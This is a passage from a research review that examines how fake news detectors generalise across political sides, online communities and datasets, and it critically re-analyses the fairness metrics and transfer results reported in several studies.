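*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) defends publisher labels on the ground that nobody has yet checked a post's claims when a platform first recommends it. Verhoeven and colleagues give much the same reason.

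### How labels can create a political gap

Suppose a detector judged all 662 articles exactly as the coders did, and a researcher scored it against the publisher labels. Its MCC would be 0.24 on left-leaning publishers and −0.05 on right-leaning ones, so the researcher would report that it works much worse on the right, although it made no mistakes on either side. The difference of 0.29 is not far below the 0.37 that Verhoeven and colleagues' detector lost when they held out the right.

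Two outlets, Palmer Report and News Busters, account for nearly all of this difference. Palmer Report, a left-wing site rated unreliable, supplied 47 of the 68 fakes from unreliable left-leaning publishers. Without these two outlets, the MCC would be 0.04 on the left and 0.00 on the right. Because one unusual outlet on each side can produce a large gap, the sample can't show that publisher labels are generally worse for the right. A test with hundreds of publishers is less sensitive to individual outlets, unless a few of them supply most of the articles.

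Park and colleagues conclude from totals that publisher labels and article labels differ much more on the left. Publisher labels count 210 left-leaning articles as fake, while article labels count only 78. On the right, the totals are 158 and 112. (One of the paper's tables gives 194 instead of 112, but the paper's other counts show that this table swaps the real and fake articles on the right.) However, errors in opposite directions cancel out in these totals. Among right-leaning publishers, the publisher labels are wrong about 108 true articles and 56 fake ones. Compared article by article, the two sets of labels match in 55% of cases for left-leaning publishers and 48% for right-leaning ones.

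Wrong labels also affect what a detector learns. Torabi Asr and Taboada (2018), in *The Data Challenge in Misinformation Detection*, trained a word-count classifier on articles labelled "trusted", "satire", "hoax" or "propaganda" according to their publisher. It reached an F1 of 0.75 on articles from other websites that were labelled the same way. They then tested it on 1,380 articles from BuzzFeed's study of the 2016 election, 1,090 of which journalists had rated mostly true. The classifier's most common label was "hoax", even for the mostly true articles.

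The classifier did better on 145 articles about claims that the fact-checking website Snopes had investigated. The articles covered many topics, and the classifier gave the labels "hoax" and "propaganda" more often to articles about false claims than to articles about true ones. Torabi Asr and Taboada, like Bozarth and Budak, suggest that true and false articles are harder to tell apart when they share a topic, so the classifier may have relied on topic as a shortcut.

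### A gap with both sides in training

Park, Ellezhuthil and colleagues had already built a detector with publisher labels in *Toward Fairness in Misinformation Detection Algorithms* (2022), using about 102,000 articles from 24 outlets. It was a random forest with hand-built features, such as sentence length, emotional words and words for political groups. For the 2023 study, the team used the same features and algorithm with the 706 article labels. Both studies split the articles randomly, with 80% for training, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

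| Labels | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, left | Accuracy, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher (2022) | 87.85% | 86.98% | 88.34% |
| Article (2023) | 74.54% | 81.50% | 65.94% |

With article labels, the detector was 15.56 points less accurate on the right than on the left. Both sides were in the training data, as they were in the election study, so the gap alone is not evidence of distribution shift.

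Most of this gap comes from the different shares of fake articles on each side. A program that called every article true would correctly classify 80.3% of left-leaning articles and 64.0% of right-leaning ones, a gap of 16.3 points. Its overall accuracy would be 73.1%, so the detector's 74.54% is barely better. The paper's baseline of 58.9% doesn't match its own counts. In the 2022 data, calling every article true would have scored only 51%, so the earlier detector had learned a great deal about its labels.

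Park and colleagues suspect that the 2022 detector had learned to recognise outlets, which would raise its score under a random split because articles from the same outlet appear in both the training and test sets. Two right-leaning sites, Drudge Report and Instapundit, supplied 87% of the right-leaning articles that counted as fake in 2022, and two of the three most useful features were the lengths of the title and the article. The coders later judged only one of 12 Drudge Report articles fake. But the 2022 detector also had about 145 times as many training articles as the later one. Training two detectors on the same 706 articles, one with publisher labels and one with article labels, would separate the effect of the labels from that of the amount of data.

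The studies also measure fairness by comparing how often the detector labels articles reliable, correctly or not. Disparate impact is the share of right-leaning articles it labels reliable divided by the share of left-leaning ones, and the statistical parity difference is the first share minus the second. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, take the ratio from US employment law, where a value below 0.8 can indicate discrimination.

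The 2022 detector had a disparate impact of 0.60, well below that limit. But under the publisher labels, 39% of right-leaning articles and 71% of left-leaning ones are reliable, so a detector that reproduced every label would score 0.55. Disparate impact can't distinguish a biased detector from an accurate one when the share of fake articles differs between the two sides, and it can't show whether the labels are fair.

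With article labels, disparate impact was 1.03. The detector passed a slightly larger share of right-leaning articles than of left-leaning ones, although fakes were nearly twice as common on the right. These figures and the accuracies imply that it caught at most about 17% of the fakes on the right and 36% on the left. If both sides had equal shares of fakes, the accuracy gap would shrink to 5 points or less. On the right, the detector mainly erred by missing fakes, whereas the detectors in the 2016 election study wrongly flagged too many credible articles there.

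### Two repairs

Reject Option Classification changes verdicts after a detector has scored the articles. It keeps confident verdicts and overrides those near the threshold to favour the side that the researchers consider disadvantaged. Park and colleagues chose the political right because conservatives had accused platforms of bias. If the uncertain zone runs from 0.4 to 0.6, a right-leaning article with a fake score of 0.55 is labelled real, while a left-leaning one with a score of 0.45 is labelled fake.

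Disparate Impact Remover changes the features before training. Feldman and colleagues designed it for decisions such as hiring. For news articles, it works like this:

1. Take one feature, such as the share of moral words, and rank the articles on each side separately.
2. At each rank, look up the value on both sides. Suppose the article at the 90th percentile has 4% moral words on the left and 8% on the right.
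3. Take the median of these values. With two groups this is the midpoint, here 6%.
4. Give both articles that value, do the same for every rank and feature, and train the detector with the labels unchanged.

Each side then has the same distribution of values for every feature, and articles keep their order within their own side. A partial repair moves a value v only some of the way to the median m:

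new value = (1 − r)v + rm

With r = 0.5, the two articles would get 5% and 7%. Park and colleagues used AIF360, an IBM software library in which r is 1 by default, but they don't report the value they used.

| Labels and repair | Accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) | Disparate impact | Parity difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher, none | 87.85% | 1.36 | 0.60 | −25.29 |
| Publisher, Reject Option | 82.67% | 1.98 | 0.93 | −3.86 |
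| Article, none | 74.54% | 15.56 | 1.03 | 3.04 |
| Article, Reject Option | 70.69% | 9.71 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| Article, Disparate Impact Remover | 75.20% | 2.39 | 1.06 | 5.25 |

Reject Option Classification worked well for the 2022 detector, whose problem was unequal pass rates. With article labels, it narrowed the accuracy gap by about a third but left the detector less accurate than a program that labels everything as true.

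Disparate Impact Remover nearly closed the accuracy gap without lowering overall accuracy. The combined figures imply accuracy of about 75% on each side, so the right gained roughly 8 points or more and the left lost at least 5. On the left, the repaired detector did worse than the 80.3% it would have scored by labeling every article real. Whether this is fairer depends on whether equal accuracy is the right goal when one side has far more fake articles.

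Both methods require a political label for each article, including the articles that the detector classifies later. This label would usually come from the publisher's politics. Neither method needs reliability labels from a new community, so a researcher could in principle align the features of left-leaning and right-leaning articles after training on only one side. Park and colleagues didn't try this. Alignment would address differences in p(x), but not conflicting labels. It could also remove useful evidence. If right-leaning articles contain more exaggeration partly because more of them are fake, giving both sides the same distribution removes a difference that the detector could have used.

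## Online forums and networks of users

A political community can also be a group of people who share news on a forum or through a network of followers. A detector can then use data about the people who share an article as well as its text. No study appears to have trained a fake news detector on one partisan group of users and tested it on another. The nearest evidence comes from studies of how accuracy varies among forums, and from tests that train a detector on one network and apply it to another that differs in subject rather than politics.

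### Uneven accuracy across Reddit forums

Weld, Ayton and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Community and Author Context to Explain the Performance and Bias*, studied where a text-based detector fails on Reddit. They collected about 54,000 Reddit posts that linked to news outlets and 54,400 tweets from outlets' official accounts, all from 2016. They labeled each post credible or deceptive based on its outlet. After balancing the two classes, they trained an LSTM, a neural network that processes text word by word, on a random 80% of the posts.

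The detector's F1 on Reddit was 0.79 overall but below 0.40 in a fifth of the forums. To explain the difference, Weld and colleagues computed hundreds of traits for each forum and author, such as how many posts they had made and how factual the outlets they linked to were. The traits included political leaning, measured by links to outlets at each of Media Bias/Fact Check's seven positions from extreme left to extreme right.

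The best predictor of a forum's F1 was the share of its test posts that were deceptive, with a correlation of 0.80. Across all of a forum's posts, F1 had a correlation of 0.36 with the share of links to extreme-right outlets and −0.43 with the share of links to highly factual outlets. Forums with more left-leaning links tended to have lower F1 scores.

Much of this is probably because F1 rises with the share of deceptive posts, even if the detector's error rates stay the same. Hardly any trait predicted recall, which does not depend on that share. The association with links to extreme-right outlets may therefore only mean that forums with many such links also have more deceptive posts.

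Traits were less informative about individual posts. The share of an author's links that went to "Questionable" outlets had the strongest correlation with the detector's confidence in the correct label, at 0.37, which explains about 14% of the variation. The split was random, so posts from the same forum could be in both the training and test sets. The study therefore shows uneven accuracy but doesn't test transfer between forums.

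Weld and colleagues also tried predicting whether a post was deceptive from its author's or forum's recent record of deceptive links, without using the text. Both methods had high precision but missed most deceptive posts, and the author's record was the better predictor. Detectors that use a network of users rely on the same kind of information.

### Detectors that use a network

A network detector represents each article and each user as a node, and links an article to everyone who shared it. It may also link users who follow one another. Each node has a list of numbers, which a graph neural network updates using the lists of the node's neighbours. In one common design, the graph attention network, the new list for node v is

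h′(v) = σ( Σ α(v,u) W h(u) )

where the sum runs over v and its neighbours, h(u) is the current list for node u, and W is a table of learned weights. The attention weights α(v,u) add up to 1 and set how much each neighbour counts. The function σ is a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. After one update, a user's numbers reflect the articles that the user shared. After two, an article's numbers also reflect what else its sharers have shared.

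Chandra, Mishra and colleagues introduced a detector of this kind, SAFER, in *Graph-based Modeling of Online Communities for Fake News Detection* (2020). It averages the numbers that represent the users who shared an article, joins the result to RoBERTa's representation of the text, and uses both to classify the article. They tested it on 20,350 celebrity stories from GossipCop, a former fact-checking website, and on 1,611 health stories. The table gives F1 for the fake class, using the best version of each network detector.

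| Information used | Celebrity stories | Health stories |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (RoBERTa) | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Whether sharers had mostly shared fakes | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Network without text | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Text and network | 0.95 | 0.63 |

The network of users was far more useful than the text for celebrity stories, but for health stories the network alone did little better than flagging every story as fake, which would have scored 0.44. In the celebrity data, 38% of users shared only fake stories, compared with 10% in the health data. A detector that learned from the celebrity data to judge stories by who shared them would therefore have much less information to use in the health data.

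Chandra and colleagues warn that a network may simply learn to associate a user with a class. When they removed users who had shared more than 10% of the articles in either class, F1 on celebrity stories fell from 0.95 to about 0.82. With a limit of 1%, it fell to between 0.65 and 0.72, depending on the version. Removing users also removes links, so some of the drop may come from less information rather than the lost shortcut.

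*The Role of User Profile for Fake News Detection* (2019) found that, in two datasets, users who tended to share fake news were more likely to lean right, while those who tended to share real news were closer to neutral. A network detector could therefore learn the shortcut of using politics as a substitute for reliability. This would produce errors like HOAX's, with more false positives on the right and more missed fakes on the left. A detector that relies only on users' records would also have no information about a community whose members have never shared a labelled article.

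Describing users by general traits doesn't solve the problem. The detectors in Han, Karunasekera and Leckie's *Graph Neural Networks with Continual Learning for Fake News Detection* (2020) used no text or user identities. They used only the timing of tweets and traits that any account has, such as its age and number of followers. F1 was about 0.81 on political stories checked by the website PolitiFact and 0.83 on GossipCop's celebrity stories, but detectors trained on either collection did poorly on the other. Han and colleagues attribute this to the very different numbers of nodes and links in the two sets of networks.

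Further training on the second collection made the detector worse on the first. One remedy penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the earlier data. With a weak penalty, a detector trained on PolitiFact and then GossipCop had an F1 of 0.64 on PolitiFact and 0.74 on GossipCop. With the strongest penalty, the scores were 0.73 and 0.68. The remedy preserves some of what the detector learned from the first collection, but it requires labels from both communities.

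### Adapting to a new network from a few labels

A platform might be able to label a handful of articles from a new community. In *A (More) Realistic Evaluation Setup for Generalisation of Community Models*, Verhoeven, Mishra and colleagues (2024) tested whether that is enough. They trained network detectors on GossipCop, then moved them to a network about COVID-19 and another about hate speech. Some of the same researchers also worked on the separate study with 488 publishers.

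| Network | Documents | Users | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop | 17,617 articles | 29,229 | 23% fake |
| CoAID (COVID-19) | 947 articles | 4,059 | 5% fake |
| TwitterHateSpeech | 16,201 tweets | 1,875 | 12% racist, 19% sexist, 69% neither |

None of these networks is a political community, and they differ in subject, size and task. The study is therefore relevant only by analogy to how well fake news detectors work on political communities they were not trained on.

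The researchers wanted the labelled examples to resemble what a moderator might see when a story starts to spread in one corner of a network. Their sampling procedure works like this:

1. Pick a user and collect everything within two steps of that user. Widen the radius until the neighbourhood contains at least k documents of each class.
2. Start short random walks from documents of each class in turn, and keep the nodes they visit until there are about 2,048.
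3. Reveal the labels of k documents per class and hide the rest.
4. Adapt the detector to this sample, then test it on documents elsewhere in the network.

During training, the procedure favours labels on documents that occur in few samples, because very active users would otherwise bring the same documents into most samples. Users start with a list of zeros so that the detector cannot recognise them individually.

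The proposed remedy is meta-learning, which trains a detector to adapt quickly. In one version, MAML, the detector starts from a shared set of weights and adjusts them using the few labels in one sample. The training program then measures the errors on other documents and changes the starting weights so that the next adjustment works better. ProtoMAML improves the detector's first guess by averaging the representations of the labelled examples in each class and initially assigning a new document to the class with the nearest average. It then adjusts the weights as MAML does.

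The scores on unseen GossipCop documents were high.

| Detector | F1, fake class | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Classes that an article's sharers usually share | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Network, ordinary training | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Network, ordinary training on small samples | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Network, best version of MAML | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Network, ProtoMAML | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The second row shows how much a detector can gain from familiar users without any text. On the other two networks, ProtoMAML did best overall, although it was among the weaker detectors on GossipCop. The next table gives its MCC after adaptation, with and without the earlier training on GossipCop.

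| Labelled examples per class | COVID-19, trained on GossipCop | COVID-19, random starting weights | Hate speech, trained on GossipCop | Hate speech, random starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

With four examples per class, ProtoMAML's MCC falls from 0.73 on GossipCop to 0.14 on CoAID, a dataset of COVID-19 news. Fake articles are rare in CoAID, but that explains only part of the drop. A detector that catches 85% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of reliable articles has an MCC of 0.72 if a quarter of the articles are fake and 0.47 if 5% are.

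Training on GossipCop added at most 0.04 to the MCC on CoAID's COVID-19 news, and it made hate speech detection slightly worse when there were only four or eight examples per class. But with the same labels, the meta-learned detectors beat one trained on small samples in the ordinary way, and without any CoAID labels that ordinary detector was close to guessing. Nobody trained a detector on all of CoAID, so S(B,B) is missing and the transfer loss is unknown.

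The F1 scores for each class show where ProtoMAML went wrong.

| Labelled examples per class | Reliable (COVID-19) | Fake (COVID-19) | Racist | Sexist | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 12 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Random guessing | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.58 |

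Performance on harmless tweets was well below random guessing. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest this happened because many of these tweets came from users who mostly posted racist or sexist ones, so the network information favored the wrong label. A credible article that circulates mainly among people who also share fake news would pose the same problem.

### Keeping only what holds across domains

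*Invariant Subgraphs for Cross-Domain Fake News Detection via Causal Disentanglement* (Gong, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) presents CSDA, a method that aims to work without labels from the new domain. It builds a graph of the original news post and the replies and reposts that follow it, instead of a graph of users, and represents each post by its text. A small network scores every post and every link between posts from 0 to 1. A reply with a score of 0.8 counts mostly towards an "invariant" part of the discussion, which should look similar in any domain, and only slightly towards a "biased" part specific to one domain.

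CSDA encodes the invariant and biased parts separately. During training, it swaps the biased parts, along with their labels, among news items and trains a second classifier to predict the swapped labels. This encourages the biased part to capture domain-specific cues. After training, CSDA uses only the classifier for the invariant part to make predictions.

Gong and colleagues trained CSDA on general news from Twitter or the Chinese platform Weibo. They tested it on COVID-19 news from both platforms and on PHEME, a collection of Twitter news on mixed topics.

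| Training data | Test data | Best other method | CSDA | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | COVID-19, Twitter | 70.3% | 71.3% | 1.0 |
| Twitter | COVID-19, Weibo | 67.2% | 70.1% | 2.9 |
| Twitter | PHEME | 58.0% | 58.4% | 0.4 |
| Weibo | COVID-19, Twitter | 62.1% | 69.7% | 7.6 |
| Weibo | COVID-19, Weibo | 73.2% | 74.1% | 0.9 |
| Weibo | PHEME | 62.6% | 67.1% | 4.5 |

The paper describes its accuracy gains of 1.23% to 12.23% as absolute, but these figures match relative gains. For example, 74.1% is 1.23% higher than 73.2%. In percentage points, the gains run from 0.4 to 7.6. The 1-point gain in the first row is smaller than the variation between training runs, which was 3 to 4 points for both methods. The method it is compared with in that row uses only text.

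An earlier version of the paper, *Less is More* (Gong, Sinnott and colleagues, 2024), reported relative gains of about 8% to 16% against fewer competitors. By its counts, 63% of the items in each COVID-19 dataset are fake, so a baseline that labels everything fake would beat CSDA's best competitor in the fourth row, where CSDA's gain is largest. CSDA beats that baseline by 7 to 11 points on the COVID-19 data.

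Labels from the new domain helped more in one case. Adding 80 labelled COVID-19 items to the training data raised CSDA's accuracy from 71.3% to 77.2% on Twitter and from 74.1% to 92.2% on Weibo.

These tests change the topic, platform and language, but not the political community. CSDA assumes that people everywhere respond to false news in some recognisable way. In one example, it gave a false post about the World Health Organization a score near zero and relied more on the replies, including one about South Korea's testing. But partisans may dispute accurate stories that hurt their side and welcome false ones that help it. If so, the same kind of reply could suggest a false story in one community and a reliable one in another, leaving CSDA with few patterns of response that hold across communities.

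### The missing test

*Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features* (2019) has nearly the right design for a political test, but it predicts whether a Reddit post will be controversial, not whether news is fake. It compares a model trained on one forum with a model trained on the test forum, which measures the transfer loss directly. Models that used the text of comments were more accurate on their own forum but lost more accuracy on others. Models that used the speed and structure of the discussion were less accurate on their own forum but transferred better, with very little loss between r/AskMen and r/AskWomen. Han and colleagues found that sharing patterns transferred badly, so structure may only transfer between communities of similar size and habits.

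A political version could use Mok and colleagues' left-to-right scale of Reddit forums. They matched the scale to 8.5 million submissions of news articles and found that a handful of hyperpartisan forums accounted for most of the politically segregated sharing. The other left-leaning and right-leaning forums probably share many of the same articles. Researchers could train one detector on left-leaning forums and another on right-leaning ones, then test both on how a new set of articles spread in the right-leaning forums. If both detectors trained on the same articles, with the same labels, any transfer loss would have to come from how the two groups share and discuss news.

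## Moving between datasets, and training methods meant to help

Few studies test a detector on a political side left out of its training, but many train a detector on one dataset and test it on another. These cross-dataset results help in judging how serious a drop in performance between political sides is. A 15-point drop on the other political side looks serious if the detector performs well on other unfamiliar news, but less so if it loses 30 points on any new dataset. The comparison is rough because a new dataset changes the topics, genres, dates and labelling rules all at once, and often the politics too.

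### Political news from different collections

Janicka, Pszona and Wawer (2019), in *Cross-Domain Failures of Fake News Detection*, trained models on four English collections and found that performance fell by 20% when the test articles came from another collection. The features most useful for detecting fakes also differed between collections.

A change of topic could explain that, so Hoy and Koulouri (2022), in *Exploring the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models*, used four datasets of political news, much of it about the 2016 US election. They combined six kinds of classifier with five kinds of features and averaged the results.

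| Training dataset | Accuracy on the same dataset | Accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| ISOT | 95% | 52% |
| Kaggle "Fake or Real" | 86% | 52% |
| Kaggle competition | 90% | 36% |
| FakeNewsNet (422 articles) | 54% | 54% |

The 36% accuracy is odd, because a detector that has learned nothing useful should get about half the articles right. In the competition data, "Hillary" and "October" were signs of real news and "Mr", "Ms" and "York" were signs of fake news, so *New York Times* articles were very likely being counted as fake. Hoy and Koulouri treat this as a bias of the dataset, but they may have read its labels the wrong way round. *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias* (Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi, 2026) trained BERT on the same competition data, and it classified 82% of ISOT articles correctly.

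If the labels were reversed, the 36% should be 64%, a drop of 26 points. The two averages of 52% would also be too low, since the competition data were among the test sets. The abstract gives the drop as around 50%, but a later paper by Hoy and Koulouri gives about 30%, which is probably more accurate. A 30% drop is still large for detectors that stayed within one topic and period.

### Twelve methods on ten datasets

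The comparison by Dell'Oglio and colleagues is much broader, covering nine trained detectors and three language models that were only prompted. Six of the trained detectors use word counts or fairly small neural networks. The other three are BERT, DeBERTa and MERMAID, a system designed for unfamiliar domains. The prompted language models' accuracy changed little from test to test.

The study's four protocols differ in what the detectors train on. The table gives the median score over the test datasets. The paper calls its scores F1, but they are plain accuracies wherever its detailed results allow a check. Always choosing each dataset's more common class would give a median of 57%.

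| Training data | BERT | DeBERTa | MERMAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training articles | 80.5% | 86.5% | not tested |
| One other dataset | 51% | 53.5% | not tested |
| 200 items from each of the ten datasets | 77% | 85% | 67% |
| All nine other datasets | 54.5% | 60% | 64.5% |

After training on one other dataset, the six simpler detectors all had medians between 50% and 52%, so the choice among them made almost no difference. A larger training set did not guarantee better transfer either. DeBERTa did better on other datasets after training on 500 celebrity stories than after training on the 44,000 articles in ISOT.

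The next table shows how well DeBERTa did on each dataset when trained on that dataset and when trained on the other nine. The last two columns are for training on the other nine.

| Test dataset | Own training data | Nine others | Real items passed | Fakes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cidii (Islamic issues) | 97% | 44% | 5% | 98% |
| NDF (Notre-Dame fire) | 87% | 47% | 17% | 94% |
| Infodemic (COVID-19) | 97% | 60% | 37% | 85% |
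| Horne (politics) | 95% | 74% | 80% | 64% |
| Politifact (politics) | 86% | 67% | 79% | 48% |
| FakeVsSatire (politics) | 78% | 60% | 13% | 93% |
| LIAR-PLUS (political statements) | 63% | 45% | 5% | 96% |
| ISOT (mostly politics) | 100% | 83% | 91% | 75% |
| Celebrity (gossip) | 82% | 65% | 48% | 82% |
| Fakes (war in Syria) | 47% | 51% | 37% | 67% |

The three largest falls are all on single-subject datasets that include social media posts. DeBERTa lost about 20 points on each of the four datasets devoted to politics. These falls measure transfer loss, because the first column gives S(B,B), which most political studies lack. They probably overstate it, because the own-dataset scores come mostly from random splits, where a detector can score well by recognising sources. The Fakes dataset shows why S(B,B) matters. DeBERTa scored 51% on it after training on the other nine datasets, but it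 did no better when trained on the dataset's own articles, so the low score is not evidence of a transfer loss.

DeBERTa flagged almost everything in Cidii, LIAR-PLUS, FakeVsSatire and NDF as fake. One likely cause is ISOT, which supplies more than 60% of the training items whenever it isn't the test set. Since Reuters wrote all of ISOT's real articles, a detector can learn that anything unlike a Reuters report is fake. Kishi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their BERT model, trained on ISOT, had a macro-F1 of 0.999 on ISOT but only 0.35 on the Kaggle competition data and 0.22 on FakeNewsNet. Its accuracy on FakeNewsNet was 28.5%, about what it would get by flagging everything, since a quarter of those articles are fake.

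DeBERTa's errors here are the opposite of those in the study with 488 publishers, where the detector passed most of the unreliable articles from the held-out right. About half of the items in the ten datasets are fake, compared with roughly one in seven of the articles from familiar sources in that study. A detector trained on few fakes tends to pass unfamiliar material, and one trained on many may flag it. The kind of error a detector makes on a new community may therefore depend as much on the mix of real and fake articles in the training community as on the mix in the new one.

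Balanced accuracy allows a rough comparison with the political tests. Averaged over the ten datasets, DeBERTa's was 83.5% with a dataset's own training data and 61% without it, a loss of 23 points. When the right was held out in the 488-publisher study, the reconstructed error rates imply a drop from 72% to 56%, or 16 points. The style detector of Potthast and colleagues lost about 6 points when either side was missing. The tests measure slightly different things, and DeBERTa had more room to drop because it started higher. Still, changing the dataset seems to reduce accuracy at least as much as changing the political side, even though two datasets may well have similar politics.

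It is harder to say which difference between datasets lowers performance. Dell'Oglio and colleagues attribute the drop in part to genre, but DeBERTa's averages offer little support for this. After training on full articles, it averaged 57% on other collections of articles and 53% on datasets of shorter texts. After training on shorter texts, it averaged 54.5% on articles and 52% on other datasets of shorter texts, so a matching genre didn't help in that case. Labelling rules probably matter too, since LIAR-PLUS labels half-true statements as real while other datasets have only true and false labels.

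### A few labels from the new dataset

The most encouraging result came from training on 200 items from each dataset. With only 2,000 training items in all, DeBERTa scored 94% on Cidii and 89% on NDF, compared with 44% and 47% when it trained on tens of thousands of items from other datasets. Its median score was almost as high as with each dataset's full training data.

The political equivalent would be to label 200 articles from the side that is missing from the training data. Most platforms could afford this, but the gain might be smaller, since a detector can also score well under this protocol by recognising sources. A fair test would take the 200 labelled articles from some right-leaning publishers and the test articles from other right-leaning publishers.

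Researchers have looked for remedies that don't need such labels. Braz and Digiampietri's systematic review, *Detecção de Fake News em Domínios Cruzados*, distinguishes two aims. Domain generalisation seeks a detector that works in many settings without adjustment, while domain adaptation tunes a detector to one new setting, often with unlabelled articles from it. The review found that researchers prefer generalisation. None of the studies of these remedies described below held out a political side for testing, so their gains are evidence only about moving between datasets.

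### Adding many more publishers

Kishi and colleagues added about 408,000 articles with publisher labels from the 2019 NELA collection to each of three smaller training sets. Average macro-F1 rose from 0.46 to 0.73 on datasets other than the detector's original one, and fell by less than one point on the original.

The smaller datasets seem to have contributed nothing to this, since a detector trained on the NELA articles alone averaged 0.74 on the same three test sets. NELA's variety of publishers probably helped, as variety also did when Verhoeven and colleagues varied the number of training publishers. Some of the benefit may instead come from publishers that appear in both the training and test sets. If NELA includes Reuters, for example, the detector's 0.96 on ISOT is partly due to recognising a familiar agency.

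Even with this much data, the detector's macro-F1 fell from 0.79 on other NELA articles from 2019 to 0.61 on those from 2020, although the same rules produced both sets of labels. The 2020 collection covers about twice as many outlets, and the share of fake articles rose from 22% to 52%, so time is only one possible reason for the drop.

The 27-point gain may depend on having NELA outlets from both political sides in the added data. Removing every outlet on one side would show how much of the gain remains when a detector has to transfer across political communities.

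Kishi and colleagues also used the NELA articles without their labels, through virtual adversarial training. This method finds the small change to an article's numerical representation that would most alter the detector's prediction, then trains the detector to make the same prediction despite the change. Macro-F1 rose by 0.7 points within datasets but fell by an average of 1.4 points between them. In the worst case, the detector trained on the Kaggle competition data dropped from 0.82 to 0.62 on ISOT. The method makes a detector's existing predictions more consistent, which doesn't help if those predictions rely on a shortcut.

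### Choosing and aligning features

If some features, such as a politician's name, predict fake news in only one dataset, an obvious remedy is to drop them. The detector will then do slightly worse on that dataset and probably better on others.

Subspace alignment keeps all the features but changes how the detector represents them. For a detector trained on A and used on B, it works like this:

1. Find the few directions in which A's articles differ most from one another, and put them in the columns of a table P(A). Do the same for unlabelled articles from B to get P(B).
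2. Represent each article x from A as x P(A) P(A)ᵀ P(B), and each article from B as x P(B).
3. Train on A's articles in their new form, then classify B's.

The product P(A)ᵀ P(B) maps A's main directions onto the closest ones in B. If the main contrast in both communities is between angry and neutral prose, but each community uses different angry words, the method may line up the two contrasts. It will also line up contrasts unrelated to reliability, such as sport versus politics.

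In *Towards universal methods for fake news detection*, Pszona, Janicka and colleagues (2022) tried both remedies and several others on five collections. With linguistic features, feature selection gave the best average improvement, at 4%. Subspace alignment was the best of the domain adaptation methods, at 3%. These gains are small compared with the 20 points or more that detectors typically lose when the dataset changes.

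Either method would be easy to try with a political side held out. Subspace alignment needs only unlabelled articles from that side, which are plentiful. Feature selection is harder, because finding features that work on both sides requires labelled articles from both. Researchers could instead choose features that work for both centrist outlets and the training side, and hope that they also work on the held-out side.

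### Style and page features

Another option is for detectors to rely on style instead of words. According to *Capturing the Style of Fake News*, which uses 103,219 documents from 223 sources, general text classifiers overfit to the sources in their training data, while two classifiers designed to rely on style remained accurate on new topics.

In *An Exploration of Features to Improve the Generalisability of Fake News Detection*, Hoy and Koulouri (2025) also changed the kind of label, which made the test harder. They trained detectors on about 21,000 NELA pages labelled according to their publisher, then tested them on pages shared on Facebook that fact-checkers had rated individually. Some detectors used words, either as counts or as representations from models such as BERT. Others used one of five sets of style features. Hoy and Koulouri then added four features of the web page itself: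 the numbers of advertisements, external links, links to Facebook and links to Twitter. They reasoned that many fake news sites exist to earn money from advertising and depend on sharing.

Hoy and Koulouri report that accuracy dropped by an average of 28 points for detectors using words and 24 points for detectors using style. This gap overstates the advantage of style, because the style detectors started from a lower score. The average scores on the Facebook pages are much closer when taken over all the classifiers trained for each kind of feature.

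| Features | Average accuracy on Facebook pages | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 65% | 70% |
| Style | 66% | 73% |
| Style and page features | 68% | 75% |

Style alone thus gained about one point on average, and the page features added another two. A reduced set of 33 features reached 76%, but that figure is somewhat optimistic because Hoy and Koulouri chose the set partly by looking at which features worked on the Facebook data. The style detectors' errors were more evenly balanced between fake and true articles. After training on the NELA pages, BERT caught 82% of the fakes but correctly classified only 53% of the true articles, while the best style detectors correctly classified more than 70% of each.

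These features may not favour the two political sides equally. Advertisements and share buttons reflect a site's business model more than any one article. If credible right-leaning sites are more often small and dependent on advertising, counting advertisements could add to the false positives that Bozarth and Budak found among them.

Emotional style can mislead detectors in a similar way. Dell'Oglio and colleagues found that even after training on posts about the Notre-Dame fire, DeBERTa wrongly flagged genuine posts in which people described their shock. The same error could affect political posts, since partisan readers are often upset about things that really happened.

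### Mixtures of specialised sub-models

A mixture of experts contains several small classifiers and a "gate" that decides how much each one counts for a given article. With experts numbered k, the score of an article x is

score(x) = Σ g(k,x) s(k,x)

where s(k,x) is the score from expert k and the weights g(k,x) add up to 1. One expert might specialise in health hoaxes and another in invented political quotes. Older systems of this kind, such as MDFEND, need to know an article's domain in advance. MERMAID's gate works from the text alone, so it can also handle an article from a domain it has never seen.

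When each of the ten datasets was left out of training in turn, MERMAID was the best of the trained detectors on six, and its average accuracy was about 4 points higher than DeBERTa's. More than half of that lead comes from a different balance of errors. On the Notre-Dame data, for example, it gained 19 points mainly by labelling far more items as real, in a dataset where most items are real. In balanced accuracy, its average lead over DeBERTa was less than 2 points.

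Even this lead may be an accident of the training data. Dell'Oglio and colleagues repeated the test without the two datasets that count satire as real, which contain about 800 of the more than 71,000 items. On the eight remaining datasets, MERMAID's average accuracy fell from 61% to 57.5%, while DeBERTa's stayed at about 58%. On two of them, MERMAID's score dropped by about 15 points, which is hard to explain unless results vary a lot from one training run to the next.

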